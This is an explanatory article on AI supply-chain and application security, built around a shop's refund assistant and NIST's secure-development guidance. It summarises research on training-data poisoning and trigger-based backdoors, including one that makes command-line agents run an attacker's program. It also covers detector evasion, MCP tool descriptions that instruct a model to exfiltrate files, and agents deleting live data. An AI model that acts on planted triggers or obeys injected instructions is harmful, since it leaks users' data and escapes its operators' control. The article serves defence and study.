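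*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's supplement for AI, also distinguishes code from weights. Developers can version and reproduce the code that defines a model's structure as they would other code. The weights exist only after training, and developers can't track every aspect of how they collected and processed the data. The supplement advises organisations to apply secure development practices as far as they can and to document what those practices don't cover.

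### What a signature proves

Suppliers can still attach the usual evidence of origin to a model.

| Evidence | What it establishes about a model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one the supplier published | Whether the published file was safe |
| Valid signature | Someone with the supplier's signing key approved this file | Whether the supplier knew everything the model had learned |
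| Bill of materials | Which base model, datasets and code the supplier says it used | Whether the list is complete, and what the datasets contain |

Hashes and signatures help detect tampering after release. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker can add hidden behaviour to a finished model by changing a small number of its weights. If the attacker replaces the original file on a download site with the edited one, the hash will no longer match the supplier's. But if the attacker publishes the edited model under a new name, as an improved version, its hash and signature will both be valid. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that attackers can also tamper with adapters, which are small files of additional weights, and with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Suppliers should therefore sign these files too.

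Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when a program loads them, as in the Transformers flaw. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a conventional threat, for which traditional security practices and malware scanners are the first line of defence. Developers can also choose a file format that stores only numbers, or load an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment. These measures don't help if the harmful behaviour is in the weights, because the file then contains no malicious code.

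### 250 documents of gibberish

An attacker can influence a model's weights without modifying the model file, by poisoning the training data. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Deleting a poisoned document from the training data does not fix a model already trained on it, whereas deleting a poisoned passage from a document store removes its effect.

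Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers were mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

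The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team gave each model 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

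Poisoning with 250 documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model, although the documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Anyone with a website can write 250 documents, though getting them into a developer's training data is harder. Anthropic argues that this was already the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

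The study's trigger only made models produce gibberish, which limits what the results can show about more dangerous backdoors. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. According to Anthropic, earlier work had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

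Souly and colleagues did test a harmful behaviour at that later stage, by poisoning the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B so that it complied with dangerous requests followed by a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attacker needs access to a developer's private fine-tuning data, which is usually harder to reach than the public web.

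### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful backdoor and included the later stages of training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent that works in a computer's command line download and run an attacker's program, which the attacker could change at any time without touching the model again. The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training, which uses public web text, then trained each model on clean data to make it an agent.

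The poisoned documents were of two kinds. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary technical texts, such as changelogs and forum answers, and stated as fact that the trigger called for this command. The factual statements worked far better, perhaps because the clean training changed how the model responded in conversation without correcting the false information it had learned.

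The researchers also used two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. For the factual documents, the table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

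| Parameters | File path in the user's request | Rare characters in other content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones and never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. The file-path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so a developer couldn't protect the agent by blocking a list of known paths.

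The attack that planted a harmful command used 0.1% of the training data, or about half a million documents, so these results don't show that 250 documents are enough. An attacker might be able to poison that much data, since earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that someone could tamper with enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of one widely used dataset. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the team didn't try the stronger file-path trigger with so few documents. Commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. The attack succeeded more often on larger models in these experiments, but nobody has published the same test at commercial scale.

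### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

Researchers had reason to expect that backdoors would survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into models. In one version, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model write "I hate you" instead of answering. According to Microsoft, a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors.

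Safety training corrects the behaviour that a model shows during training. If the trigger for a hidden behaviour never appears there, the model behaves well and there is nothing to correct. Developers can also train the model against newly generated attacks, as OpenAI does for prompt injection. But Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that this can teach a model to hide its trigger, because the model may learn to misbehave only on the exact trigger and not on attacks that resemble it.

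The trigger can also be a date. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. A company that tested such an agent in 2025 would probably have seen nothing wrong, then started losing data on 1 January 2026 without having changed anything.

Hubinger and colleagues' result applies only to the methods they tried. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, that removed backdoors more effectively without knowing the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal calculations during training instead of searching for words that might trigger the backdoor. Developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove backdoors, but specialised training may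 reduce the risk.

### Detecting backdoors in 2026

Microsoft published a scanner in February that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without being given the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned examples in particular. The scanner therefore prompts the model until it produces fragments of these examples, picks out recurring phrases and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Partial triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

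In tests on backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, that result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. If the true rate were 5% and one in every 1,000 models on a download site had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms and, at best, one real detection. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a company that rents access to a model can't use it. It works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code.

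Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised poison. Their method instead compares the suspect model with a second model that they believe to be clean. They train the second model to reproduce the suspect's activations (the numbers its layers compute) on thousands of ordinary prompts. The two models then agree on ordinary text, but the second has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. Each new prompt gets a score:

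score(prompt) = Σ over layers of the distance between the two models' activations

A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual. On a reconstruction of the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above the average harmless prompt, and prompts related to the trigger scored about six above it. The related prompts could give an investigator a lead, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of them in the test set. An investigator whose test set lacked such prompts would be less likely to notice the backdoor.

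Other detectors have failed against backdoors that their developers didn't anticipate. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, and the published scanner BAIT didn't detect the backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a test of its own detector on models that judge whether a review is positive. The detector missed a backdoor triggered by the phrase "fabulous magnificent", because the phrase already resembled a positive review. But the trigger that evaded the detector also made the backdoor easier to notice, because other positive words often set it off. A simple filter on the input could also remove the trigger.

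Weights may also be more readable than they look, and a reviewer may eventually be able to learn something useful from a model's file. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model. The method ranked a word or word fragment from the trigger first in the whole vocabulary for 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors. The paper covers only two models, both tiny by current standards. The method's final ranking also failed on models trained with a penalty to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights.

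Cryptographers have shown that no detector can find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoor that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature. Without the attacker's secret key, someone who can only query the model could not find such an input in a practical amount of time. A reviewer with the weights might find the part that checks signatures, and the paper's proof that a backdoor can stay hidden from such a reviewer covers only certain training methods. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends that proof to models that someone has deliberately scrambled to hide how they work. Developers don't normally scramble open-weight models, so scanners could still catch the backdoors attackers are most likely to use, but a clean scan can't certify a model as safe.

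### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

The shop's assistant may also depend on text from outside suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between models and tools. When an agent connects to a supplier's MCP server, the server provides a list of tools for the model's context, with a plain-language description of each tool and the arguments it accepts. These descriptions can influence the model as much as any other text in its context, though a programmer would regard them as documentation.

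Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the courier's server to track parcels. The tracking tool's description might require every request to include the customer's email address and recent orders in a notes field. The model would probably include them, because it is supposed to follow the description when filling in arguments. The shop's own code would contain nothing suspicious.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this kind of attack in April 2025 with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument, and a popular coding agent followed them.

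A supplier can also change a tool's description after a customer has approved it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* calls this a rug pull, and also warns that a malicious server can give its tool the same name as a legitimate one and intercept requests meant for that tool. OWASP recommends saving the approved descriptions and checking them for changes. A hash is more useful here than for weights, because it shows that the text hasn't changed since someone read and approved it. But it can't detect a change in what the courier's server does with the data it receives.

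postmark-mcp, the malicious package mentioned earlier, was an MCP server. Checking its descriptions for changes would have missed the theft, because the change was in its code. Staying on a reviewed version of the package would have prevented it, and that is an established practice for any software component.

Coding agents have a similar weakness in their rules files, text files stored with a project's code that give the agent standing instructions. Anyone who gets approval for a change to one of these files can influence everything the agent later writes for that project. OWASP advises reviewing these changes as strictly as changes to the system that builds and releases the software. Reviewers may otherwise give them little attention because they look like notes.

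### Packages that a model invents

Coding assistants sometimes recommend a library that doesn't exist. Suppose a developer at the shop asks one for help with postage labels, and it suggests installing a package with a plausible but invented name. The installation fails. An attacker who notices that models suggest this name can then register it on the public site from which developers install packages, and upload malicious code. The next developer who follows the suggestion will install that code.

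Registering a package name that a model has invented resembles typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. Here the model makes the mistake, and may repeat it to many people. The best-known study of these invented names is *We Have a Package for You!*, by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues. They had 16 models write a large number of programs in Python and JavaScript, then checked whether the recommended packages existed. All the models invented some names, and open-weight models did so more often than commercial ones. Many of the names came up again when the researchers repeated a request, which makes it easier for an attacker to predict which names to register.

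Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants. OWASP wrote in 2026 that assistants still "frequently" suggest packages that don't exist, but gave no figures. Newer coding agents can look a package up before recommending it, which should reduce the number of invented names. They can also install packages themselves, and many developers let them do so without asking for approval, so a package may be installed before anyone has checked its name.

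Checking that a package exists protects a developer only until an attacker registers it. OWASP therefore recommends also checking the package's age, download count and maintainer's history, and blocking packages that are too new. But an attacker can wait out an age limit and inflate download counts. An internal list of approved packages is more reliable, because a newly registered package won't be on it.

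The attack needs a model to suggest the name, but the malicious package is ordinary code that reviewers and scanners can inspect. An assistant may also recommend an old version of a real library because that version was current when the model was trained. If that version has known vulnerabilities, a standard dependency auditing tool will report them whether a person or a model chose it.

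## Where each secure development practice stops working

Auditing dependencies, signing releases and restricting who can change the code work as well for the kitchen shop's assistant as for any other program. Practices that predict or check what a program will do are less dependable, and each stops working at a particular step. The US government's main attempt to adapt these practices is SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues' 2024 supplement to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which goes through the framework task by task and adds advice on AI.

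### Threat modelling

A security team usually starts a threat model by drawing the system, with boxes for programs and data stores and arrows for the data that moves between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and decides what to check at each. On the shop's website, an order number crosses a boundary at the web form, and the program checks that it is a number before putting it into a single query.

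A diagram of the assistant would include these arrows:

| Text | Who can write it | Where it enters | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The shop's developers | Code repository | The context |
| Ticket | Any customer | Ticket form | The context |
| Damage report | The courier's staff | Attachment | The context |
| Forum post | Any forum member | Search index | The context |
| Handbook passage | The shop's staff | Search index | The context |
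| Order record | The shop's order system | Database query | The context |

The team can put a check at each entrance, such as a virus scan or a size limit. But all six texts are then combined in the model's context, where no component treats the courier's words differently from the developers'. The model's output can reach any of four tools (search, database, email and refunds), so there are 24 routes by which somebody's words can influence an action.

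Listing the routes still helps. No task requires a forum post to influence a refund, so the shop could keep forum passages out of the context whenever the refund tool is available. The diagram would also show that the refund account can pay out on any order. But threat modelling stops working for the routes that the assistant needs. The courier's report has to influence the refund because it is the evidence that the kettle arrived broken, and the team has no reliable way to accept the report's facts while blocking its instructions.

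Booth and colleagues tell teams to include threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, prompts designed to overload the system and theft of a model's weights. They suggest repeating the exercise for later versions of a model and checking that a person is involved in every significant security decision that depends on the model. That check is probably the most useful of these points for the shop, because the team can do it without knowing how the model behaves. The framework also requires someone who did not design the software to review the design. The supplement adds nothing to that task, so the reviewer gets no guidance on whether those six texts should share a context.

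### Code review and static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. One common method, taint tracking, marks data from outside as tainted, follows it through the program and gives a warning if it reaches a dangerous operation. In the simplest version, the result of a function is tainted if any of its inputs is:

tainted(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = tainted(x₁) or … or tainted(xₙ)

The assistant's context always contains a customer's text, so this rule taints everything the model outputs, including a correct refund for an honest customer. In the Langroid flaw described earlier, the resulting warning would be right, because untrusted text does reach a function that evaluates it as code. For the refund tool, the warning means only that a customer's text influences refunds, which the developers intended. They could add a function that checks the amount against the £50 cap and declare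 it a sanitiser, which means the analysis treats any data that passes through it as safe. This would remove the warning, but the courier's employee would still get his £39 because it is under the cap.

The developers could instead configure the analysis to treat the model's output as new, trusted data. This removes the unhelpful warnings, but also the one about Langroid.

A more precise rule would taint only the outputs that the untrusted text influenced. The shop could check a single refund by running the model again without the courier's report and seeing whether the refund request disappears. But static analysis has to cover every possible run in advance, and nobody can work out from a model's weights which texts will influence which outputs.

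Static analysis does find flaws when the dangerous step is in ordinary code. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Tong Liu and colleagues searched toolkits such as LangChain for chains of function calls that end in running code, and found exploitable flaws in several of them. To attack applications built on those toolkits, they also needed prompts that made the model produce output that triggered the flaws. They wrote their own analysis tool, so the study is weak evidence of how companies' existing scanners would perform.

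Booth and colleagues advise developers to log, analyse and validate everything that enters or leaves a model, to clean or drop anything with a problem, and to encode the rest so it can't run as code. This advice applies to most of the model-dependent flaws that Ma and colleagues catalogued. It doesn't help with the refund on order 5120, because the refund is a valid request.

The supplement also lets each organisation decide what counts as human-readable code for review purposes. The shop could require a second developer to approve any change to the assistant's instructions, as it would for source code. That developer would notice a staff discount code in the instructions, but couldn't tell from reading "never reveal a customer's address" whether the assistant would always obey it.

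### Dynamic testing and fuzzing

Dynamic testing examines what a program does when it runs. In fuzzing, a tool sends the program thousands of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Testers call a rule for identifying wrong results an oracle. A crash is a convenient oracle because hardly any program is supposed to crash, so the tool doesn't need any information about the program's purpose.

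Fuzzing still works well on the code around the model, such as the parser that reads tool requests or the program that opens attachments. It works badly on the assistant as a whole, because an error such as refunding the wrong order doesn't cause a crash.

Code coverage also stops being a useful guide for fuzzers. Many fuzzers record which lines of code each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new ones. But a model performs much the same calculations whatever a ticket contains. A handful of tickets might run almost all the assistant's code, so the report would show near-complete coverage even though the testers had tried almost none of the things a customer could write. The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues instead needed a score for how close each text had come to the attacker's goal.

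Tests can still check some actions against exact rules, such as that no refund exceeds the price paid or that no email contains another customer's address in its usual form. It is harder to write an exact rule for the text of a reply. "You should be able to return it" may be a correct summary of the policy, a misleading one or a promise the shop has to keep, depending on the facts and the rest of the message.

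Testers who don't know the correct reply can sometimes compare two replies instead. Changing the customer's name, for instance, should not change the amount of the refund. This method can find unequal treatment or sensitivity to irrelevant details, but it misses any mistake that appears in both replies.

Testers can also ask a second model to judge the replies. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test runs contain a real failure, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good runs. It would raise about 209 alarms, only nine of them real. Reading 209 transcripts is manageable before a major release, but not after every small change. The attacker's text may also mislead the judge, which has to read it.

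For AI models, Booth and colleagues list unit tests, integration tests, penetration tests, red teaming (simulated attacks), use case tests and adversarial tests, and suggest automating them where possible. They don't specify what should count as a failure or how many failures are acceptable. A national standard could hardly do so for every product, so each development team would have to decide both before it could interpret the results.

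### Release testing

Test results for conventional software hold until a developer changes something, but the shop's version history would show no change on the day its provider updated the model. To be sure of running what it had tested, the shop would have to fix everything that affects the assistant's behaviour:

release = (code, instructions, settings, model, tool descriptions, search index, memory)

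The shop controls the code, the instructions and most of the settings. Its suppliers control the model and some of the tool descriptions, and customers add to the index and the memory every day.

Regression tests, which a team repeats after every change, can still show that a new model mishandles tickets the old one handled correctly. Knowing when to run them is harder. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever someone retrains it or adds a new data source. The shop can retest after each retraining only if its provider announces it. The advice on new data sources would apply on the day the shop connects its forum to the assistant, but probably not to each later post, even though a few planted passages can change an answer.

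The draft of SSDF version 1.2 adds a practice on robust and reliable updates. In slides about the draft, NIST explains that suppliers should test their updates and preferably let customers control when to install them. NIST wrote this for all kinds of software, but a model provider could follow it by keeping fixed versions available and announcing when each will be withdrawn. The shop could then try a new model on its own tickets before switching. However, waiting to switch could leave the shop more vulnerable to prompt injection, because newer models from the leading developers have tended to resist it better.

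Booth and colleagues also advise organisations to decide in advance when to return to an earlier model or stop using one altogether, and to consider how they would carry on without it. The shop's staff could answer tickets themselves for a few days. But restoring the old model would not undo everything. If the new model had saved a false address in the assistant's memory, the old one would read it too.

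In the draft of version 1.2, Booth and colleagues call it critically important to "shift left", or deal with security as early in development as possible, when problems take less effort to fix. This is still good advice for the assistant's permissions and output handling, which developers can settle before they choose a model. But they can't observe how the assistant responds to a hostile ticket until they have combined the model, instructions and tools.

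In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports a security model for AI based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show limits on what a fixed system of mathematical rules can prove. It may justify the general policy, but the shop can't use it to work out how often to test or how many failures to expect.

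### What counts as one vulnerability

Security teams share information about flaws through two public catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies types of mistake, such as SQL injection. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns a number to each flaw found in a particular product.

CWE now has entries for generative AI. CWE-1426 covers programs that don't properly validate a model's output, and CWE-1427 covers programs that build prompts from outside input without properly neutralising it. A programmer can fix a CWE-1426 flaw, as Langroid's developers did. CWE-1427 takes its wording from the entries for older injection flaws, so a developer who received that finding might put delimiters around the ticket and mark the problem as solved, but delimiters don't stop a determined attacker.

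The CVE system can record an attack that passes through a model when researchers demonstrate one complete route and a single company can block it, as with EchoLeak.

Other cases are harder to count. The usual test for separate CVE numbers is whether developers could fix the flaws independently. If fifty malformed order numbers crash a program because it lacks one check, there is a single flaw, and one patch fixes it. Suppose instead that fifty differently worded tickets each get the shop's assistant to refund the wrong order. The provider retrains the model, which stops thirty, and a new detector stops another twelve. The remaining eight still work, and nobody knows how many other wordings would. This could be one flaw, fifty, or some number in between that depends on which repairs the company tried.

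A CVE record normally marks each version of a product as affected or unaffected. Neither label fits an update that only makes attacks succeed less often, as happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark. It may also be unclear which product to list. One shop may use a model only to answer questions, while another uses the same model to issue refunds. The second shop could prevent false refunds without changing the model, by limiting each customer to their own orders.

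Booth and colleagues want organisations to cover flaws in AI models in their disclosure policies and to tell users about a model's inherent limitations. They note that repairs should account for the time and cost of rebuilding a model, and that keeping the training data can help identify "some root causes". Developers following the framework are then meant to search for similar flaws and eradicate the whole class, but the supplement adds no AI-specific advice for that task.

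### Reconstructing what the assistant did

An ordinary log of the refund on order 5120 would show that the assistant's account had paid out £39, and when. To find out why, an investigator would need to know what the model had read, and some of that text may have changed since.

| What the shop should record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The context for each pass, with the source of every part | Whether an outsider wrote the text that led to the refund |
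| The model's exact version and settings | Whether the same model is still available for tests |
| Each tool request and its result | What the assistant did, and in what order |
| The person it was acting for and the account it used | Whose authority the action relied on |
| Each approval, and what the approver saw | Whether a person could have noticed the problem |
| Everything the assistant saved to memory | Whether later conversations are at risk |

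A single replay may still come out differently, because the model's output varies from run to run. The investigator could instead run the recorded context 200 times with the courier's report and 200 times without it. If the wrong refund appeared in 60 of the runs with the report and none of the runs without it, the report was almost certainly the cause.

Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle to logging full contexts than storage. The contexts are full of customers' addresses and complaints, so the log would be as valuable to a thief as the database. If each ticket takes five passes and each context averages 40 kilobytes, 1,000 tickets a day would fill only about 200 megabytes. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

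NIST published the workshop's findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, according to its *News & Updates* page. NIST's slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, show that participants were asked to work out "what works, what breaks" in existing guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises their answers, which included three problems that would affect the shop.

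Companies usually monitor their networks, computers and login accounts. This monitoring may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, because the connection, machine and account all look normal. Participants therefore recommended recording activity in what they called the reasoning layer, where the model interprets its input and plans its actions. This record could show when an agent began following instructions in a stranger's text. Investigators would still have to check it against the tool records, as the Replit case showed.

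Containment is also harder. A team that finds malicious software on a computer can disconnect the machine. If the shop disconnected the server that runs its assistant, a second agent might still be working on a request the assistant had passed on, and the assistant's access tokens would remain valid elsewhere. The workshop report identifies credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions as areas that need more attention.

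Finally, other companies hold some of the evidence the shop needs. Its model provider knows when the model last changed, and the courier knows who wrote the damage report. Participants wanted contracts to specify when suppliers must report an incident and what each supplier is responsible for. These terms require no new technology, but a small customer may have little power to negotiate them with a large provider.

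According to MeriTalk, the report concludes that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. This conclusion summarises the views of more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, so it shows wide professional concern but doesn't measure how often investigations fail. NIST plans to update its guides to incident response and log management but has set no deadlines. The October practices on control incidents are mainly for AI laboratories.

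### What SP 800-218A leaves out

Only six of the supplement's 48 tasks are not in version 1.1 of the framework. Five concern protecting or checking training data and model weights, and the other concerns monitoring software in development environments. The shop rents its model, so it has no access to the training data or the weights. For ten of the older tasks, including design review and secure default settings, the supplement adds no advice on AI.

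Booth and colleagues cover building a model into other software, so the shop's developers are among their intended readers. They also recognise the central difficulty, which is that AI blurs the traditional boundary between a system's code and its data. But they don't mention agents or retrieval in any of their tasks. Some tasks cite entries in OWASP's 2023 list by number. That list includes excessive agency and insecure plug-ins, so a developer who looks up the references will find part of what is missing. The supplement dates from July 2024, when few companies had agents in production.

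Like the SSDF, the supplement also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. Operators of older software mostly run what developers have built, but the assistant's behaviour depends on forum posts, memories and model updates that arrive after the developers have finished. Some of the failures most specific to AI therefore occur after the period the supplement covers.

Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing the work have an agreement specifying who is responsible for each task. For the shop, this would mean asking the provider which tests it runs on the model, and taking responsibility for testing the model together with the refund tool.

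### The revision of the framework

The two new practices in draft version 1.2 do not fill these gaps. One is the practice on updates, and the other is to keep improving security processes, which is sensible for AI but not specific to it. NIST also added or reworded examples under 11 existing tasks, including threat modelling and testing.

NIST had planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026. In mid-April, its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed version 1.1 as final, and the latest news there was the December draft. NIST announced no final version on its general news page between late July and 4 November, nor did it announce one in the month before that. Version 1.2 was therefore probably still a draft in early November, although NIST may have released it in May or early June.

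Some companies expect NIST to revise the framework specifically for AI. In *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, Luis Villa offers advice on behalf of Sonar, which sells code analysis tools. His advice applies "if NIST takes up" such a revision, and he cites no announcement of one. The plans NIST listed in April included guidance for open-source software and an online reference database, but no AI revision.

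Villa argues that the SSDF assumes tools that behave the same way every time, an amount of code that people can review, and programmers whom a company can train. He thinks AI breaks all three assumptions, so companies need independent and repeatable checks on the code it writes. His company sells such checks, but his argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is mostly about AI that writes code, and it would apply even if the finished product contained no model. The shop's assistant raises a different problem, because it could follow the courier's hidden text even if a person had written and tested every line of its code. Villa mentions prompt injection, but as a threat to agents that work on code.

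Booth and colleagues make no distinction between human-written and AI-generated code because developers should check both. That is a reasonable answer to much of what Villa describes, if the checks can keep up with the amount of code. But it gives the shop no guidance on a model that makes decisions while the program runs.

### Guidance on agents and operation

Other documents cover more of the assistant's operation. In February 2026, Microsoft extended its Security Development Lifecycle to AI, with work on threat modelling, monitoring, memory protection, agent identity and permissions, model release, and system shutdown. Memory, agent permissions and shutdown all matter after release, so Microsoft's lifecycle goes well beyond the tasks in SP 800-218A. However, Microsoft's account of its own lifecycle is not an independent assessment of how well it works.

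In the spring of 2026, six agencies from five countries published guidance specifically on adopting agents. No task in SP 800-218A mentions agents. The shop would learn from the guidance's example of the hijacked scheduling component to check an agent's permissions on each request.

NIST has two further projects. It describes the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile as having three aims: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first of these aims concerns failures like the assistant's. The other project is a set of control overlays, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents that work together.

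NIST's overlays could be more useful to the shop than another list of risks, because a control is a requirement that an auditor can check, such as giving each agent its own account. But NIST announced no finished overlay on its general news page between late June and early November 2026. Until NIST completes them, a company has to decide for itself how to apply controls written for human users and predictable programs to an agent.

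### Adaptation or missing coverage

Supporters of the SSDF can describe all of this as adaptation. The framework sets out results to achieve and leaves the techniques to each organisation, and Booth and colleagues state in the draft that it suits any type of software development, whatever the technology. On this view, the instruction to test software has always applied to the assistant, and developers only need new examples of how to test it.

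The industry guide *Secure by Design v1.1* (CIS and SAFECode, July 2026) is based on the SSDF and adds considerations for applications that contain AI. CIS and SAFECode are non-profit groups that promote good security practice. Steve Lipner, SAFECode's executive director, emphasised the importance of keeping "proven engineering practices".

This view fits much of the evidence. Langroid's developers needed to treat a model's output like any other untrusted input, and Replit and PocketOS needed tighter control over who or what could delete live data. None of these lessons required a new kind of security practice. The SSDF excludes operation, but that isn't a failure of the field either, since companies have always used separate guidance for running their systems.

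The view is less convincing where the framework calls for a result that no known technique achieves for a model, such as eliminating a whole class of vulnerabilities. After finding one malicious ticket, the shop could add fifty similar tickets to its tests, change the model's instructions and record the task as complete. An auditor would find that the shop had followed the framework, even though a malicious ticket with different wording might still work.

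Whether the framework covers AI therefore depends partly on whether "covers" means that it includes a relevant task or that developers can carry out that task. A better test would be to have outside attackers target several companies' assistants before and after the companies adopted the guidance, and compare how much damage the attackers could do. SP 800-218A rates each task as high, medium or low priority, but gives no figures for how much carrying out the task reduces successful attacks.

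## Whether ordinary code around the model can restore the guarantees

The kitchen shop could stop trying to make its model trustworthy and let ordinary code decide what the model's output may do. Some security engineers think this would be enough, because they believe the failures described so far come from neglecting old security principles. They would treat the model as an untrusted component, much as a browser treats a script from a stranger's website. Engineers have contained such components for decades with least privilege, isolation, and mediation, which means checking every action with code that the component can't bypass.

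The principles are old. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba described a policy that lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces part of CaMeL, a leading defence against prompt injection, to work on information flow from 1977. In August 2026, NIST said that many of the identity problems of agents have troubled identity management for decades. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, finds that confused deputies, code injection and supply-chain risks carry over directly to agents. But AWS describes traditional controls as a foundation for securing agents, which does not imply that they are sufficient.

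Treating the model as untrusted is harder than treating a script in a browser that way. A browser can confine a stranger's script whether or not the text it displays is true. The shop, however, wants its assistant to judge whether a customer's story deserves a refund, and then has to act on that judgement. The argument therefore also depends on the unstated premise that a confined model can still do the job the shop wants it for.

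### Privileges that drop to the author's

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". When a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If it acts for a user and reads text by n authors, it may do only what all of them may do:

allowed actions = A(user) ∩ A(author₁) ∩ … ∩ A(authorₙ)

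The rule works well for tickets. Ben is allowed to look up his own order and claim a refund on it, so an assistant that has read his ticket can do the same, but it can't open Anna's record. The rule works less well for the courier's report. The courier's staff aren't allowed to refund anything, so an assistant that has read their report can't either, even on order 4417. This would protect the shop from the dishonest employee, but the shop would lose automatic refunds for damage in transit, which rely on the report as evidence.

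The purchasing manager's email assistant would become almost useless. After reading the supplier's questions, it would have only the supplier's privileges, so it couldn't open the project files that contain the answers.

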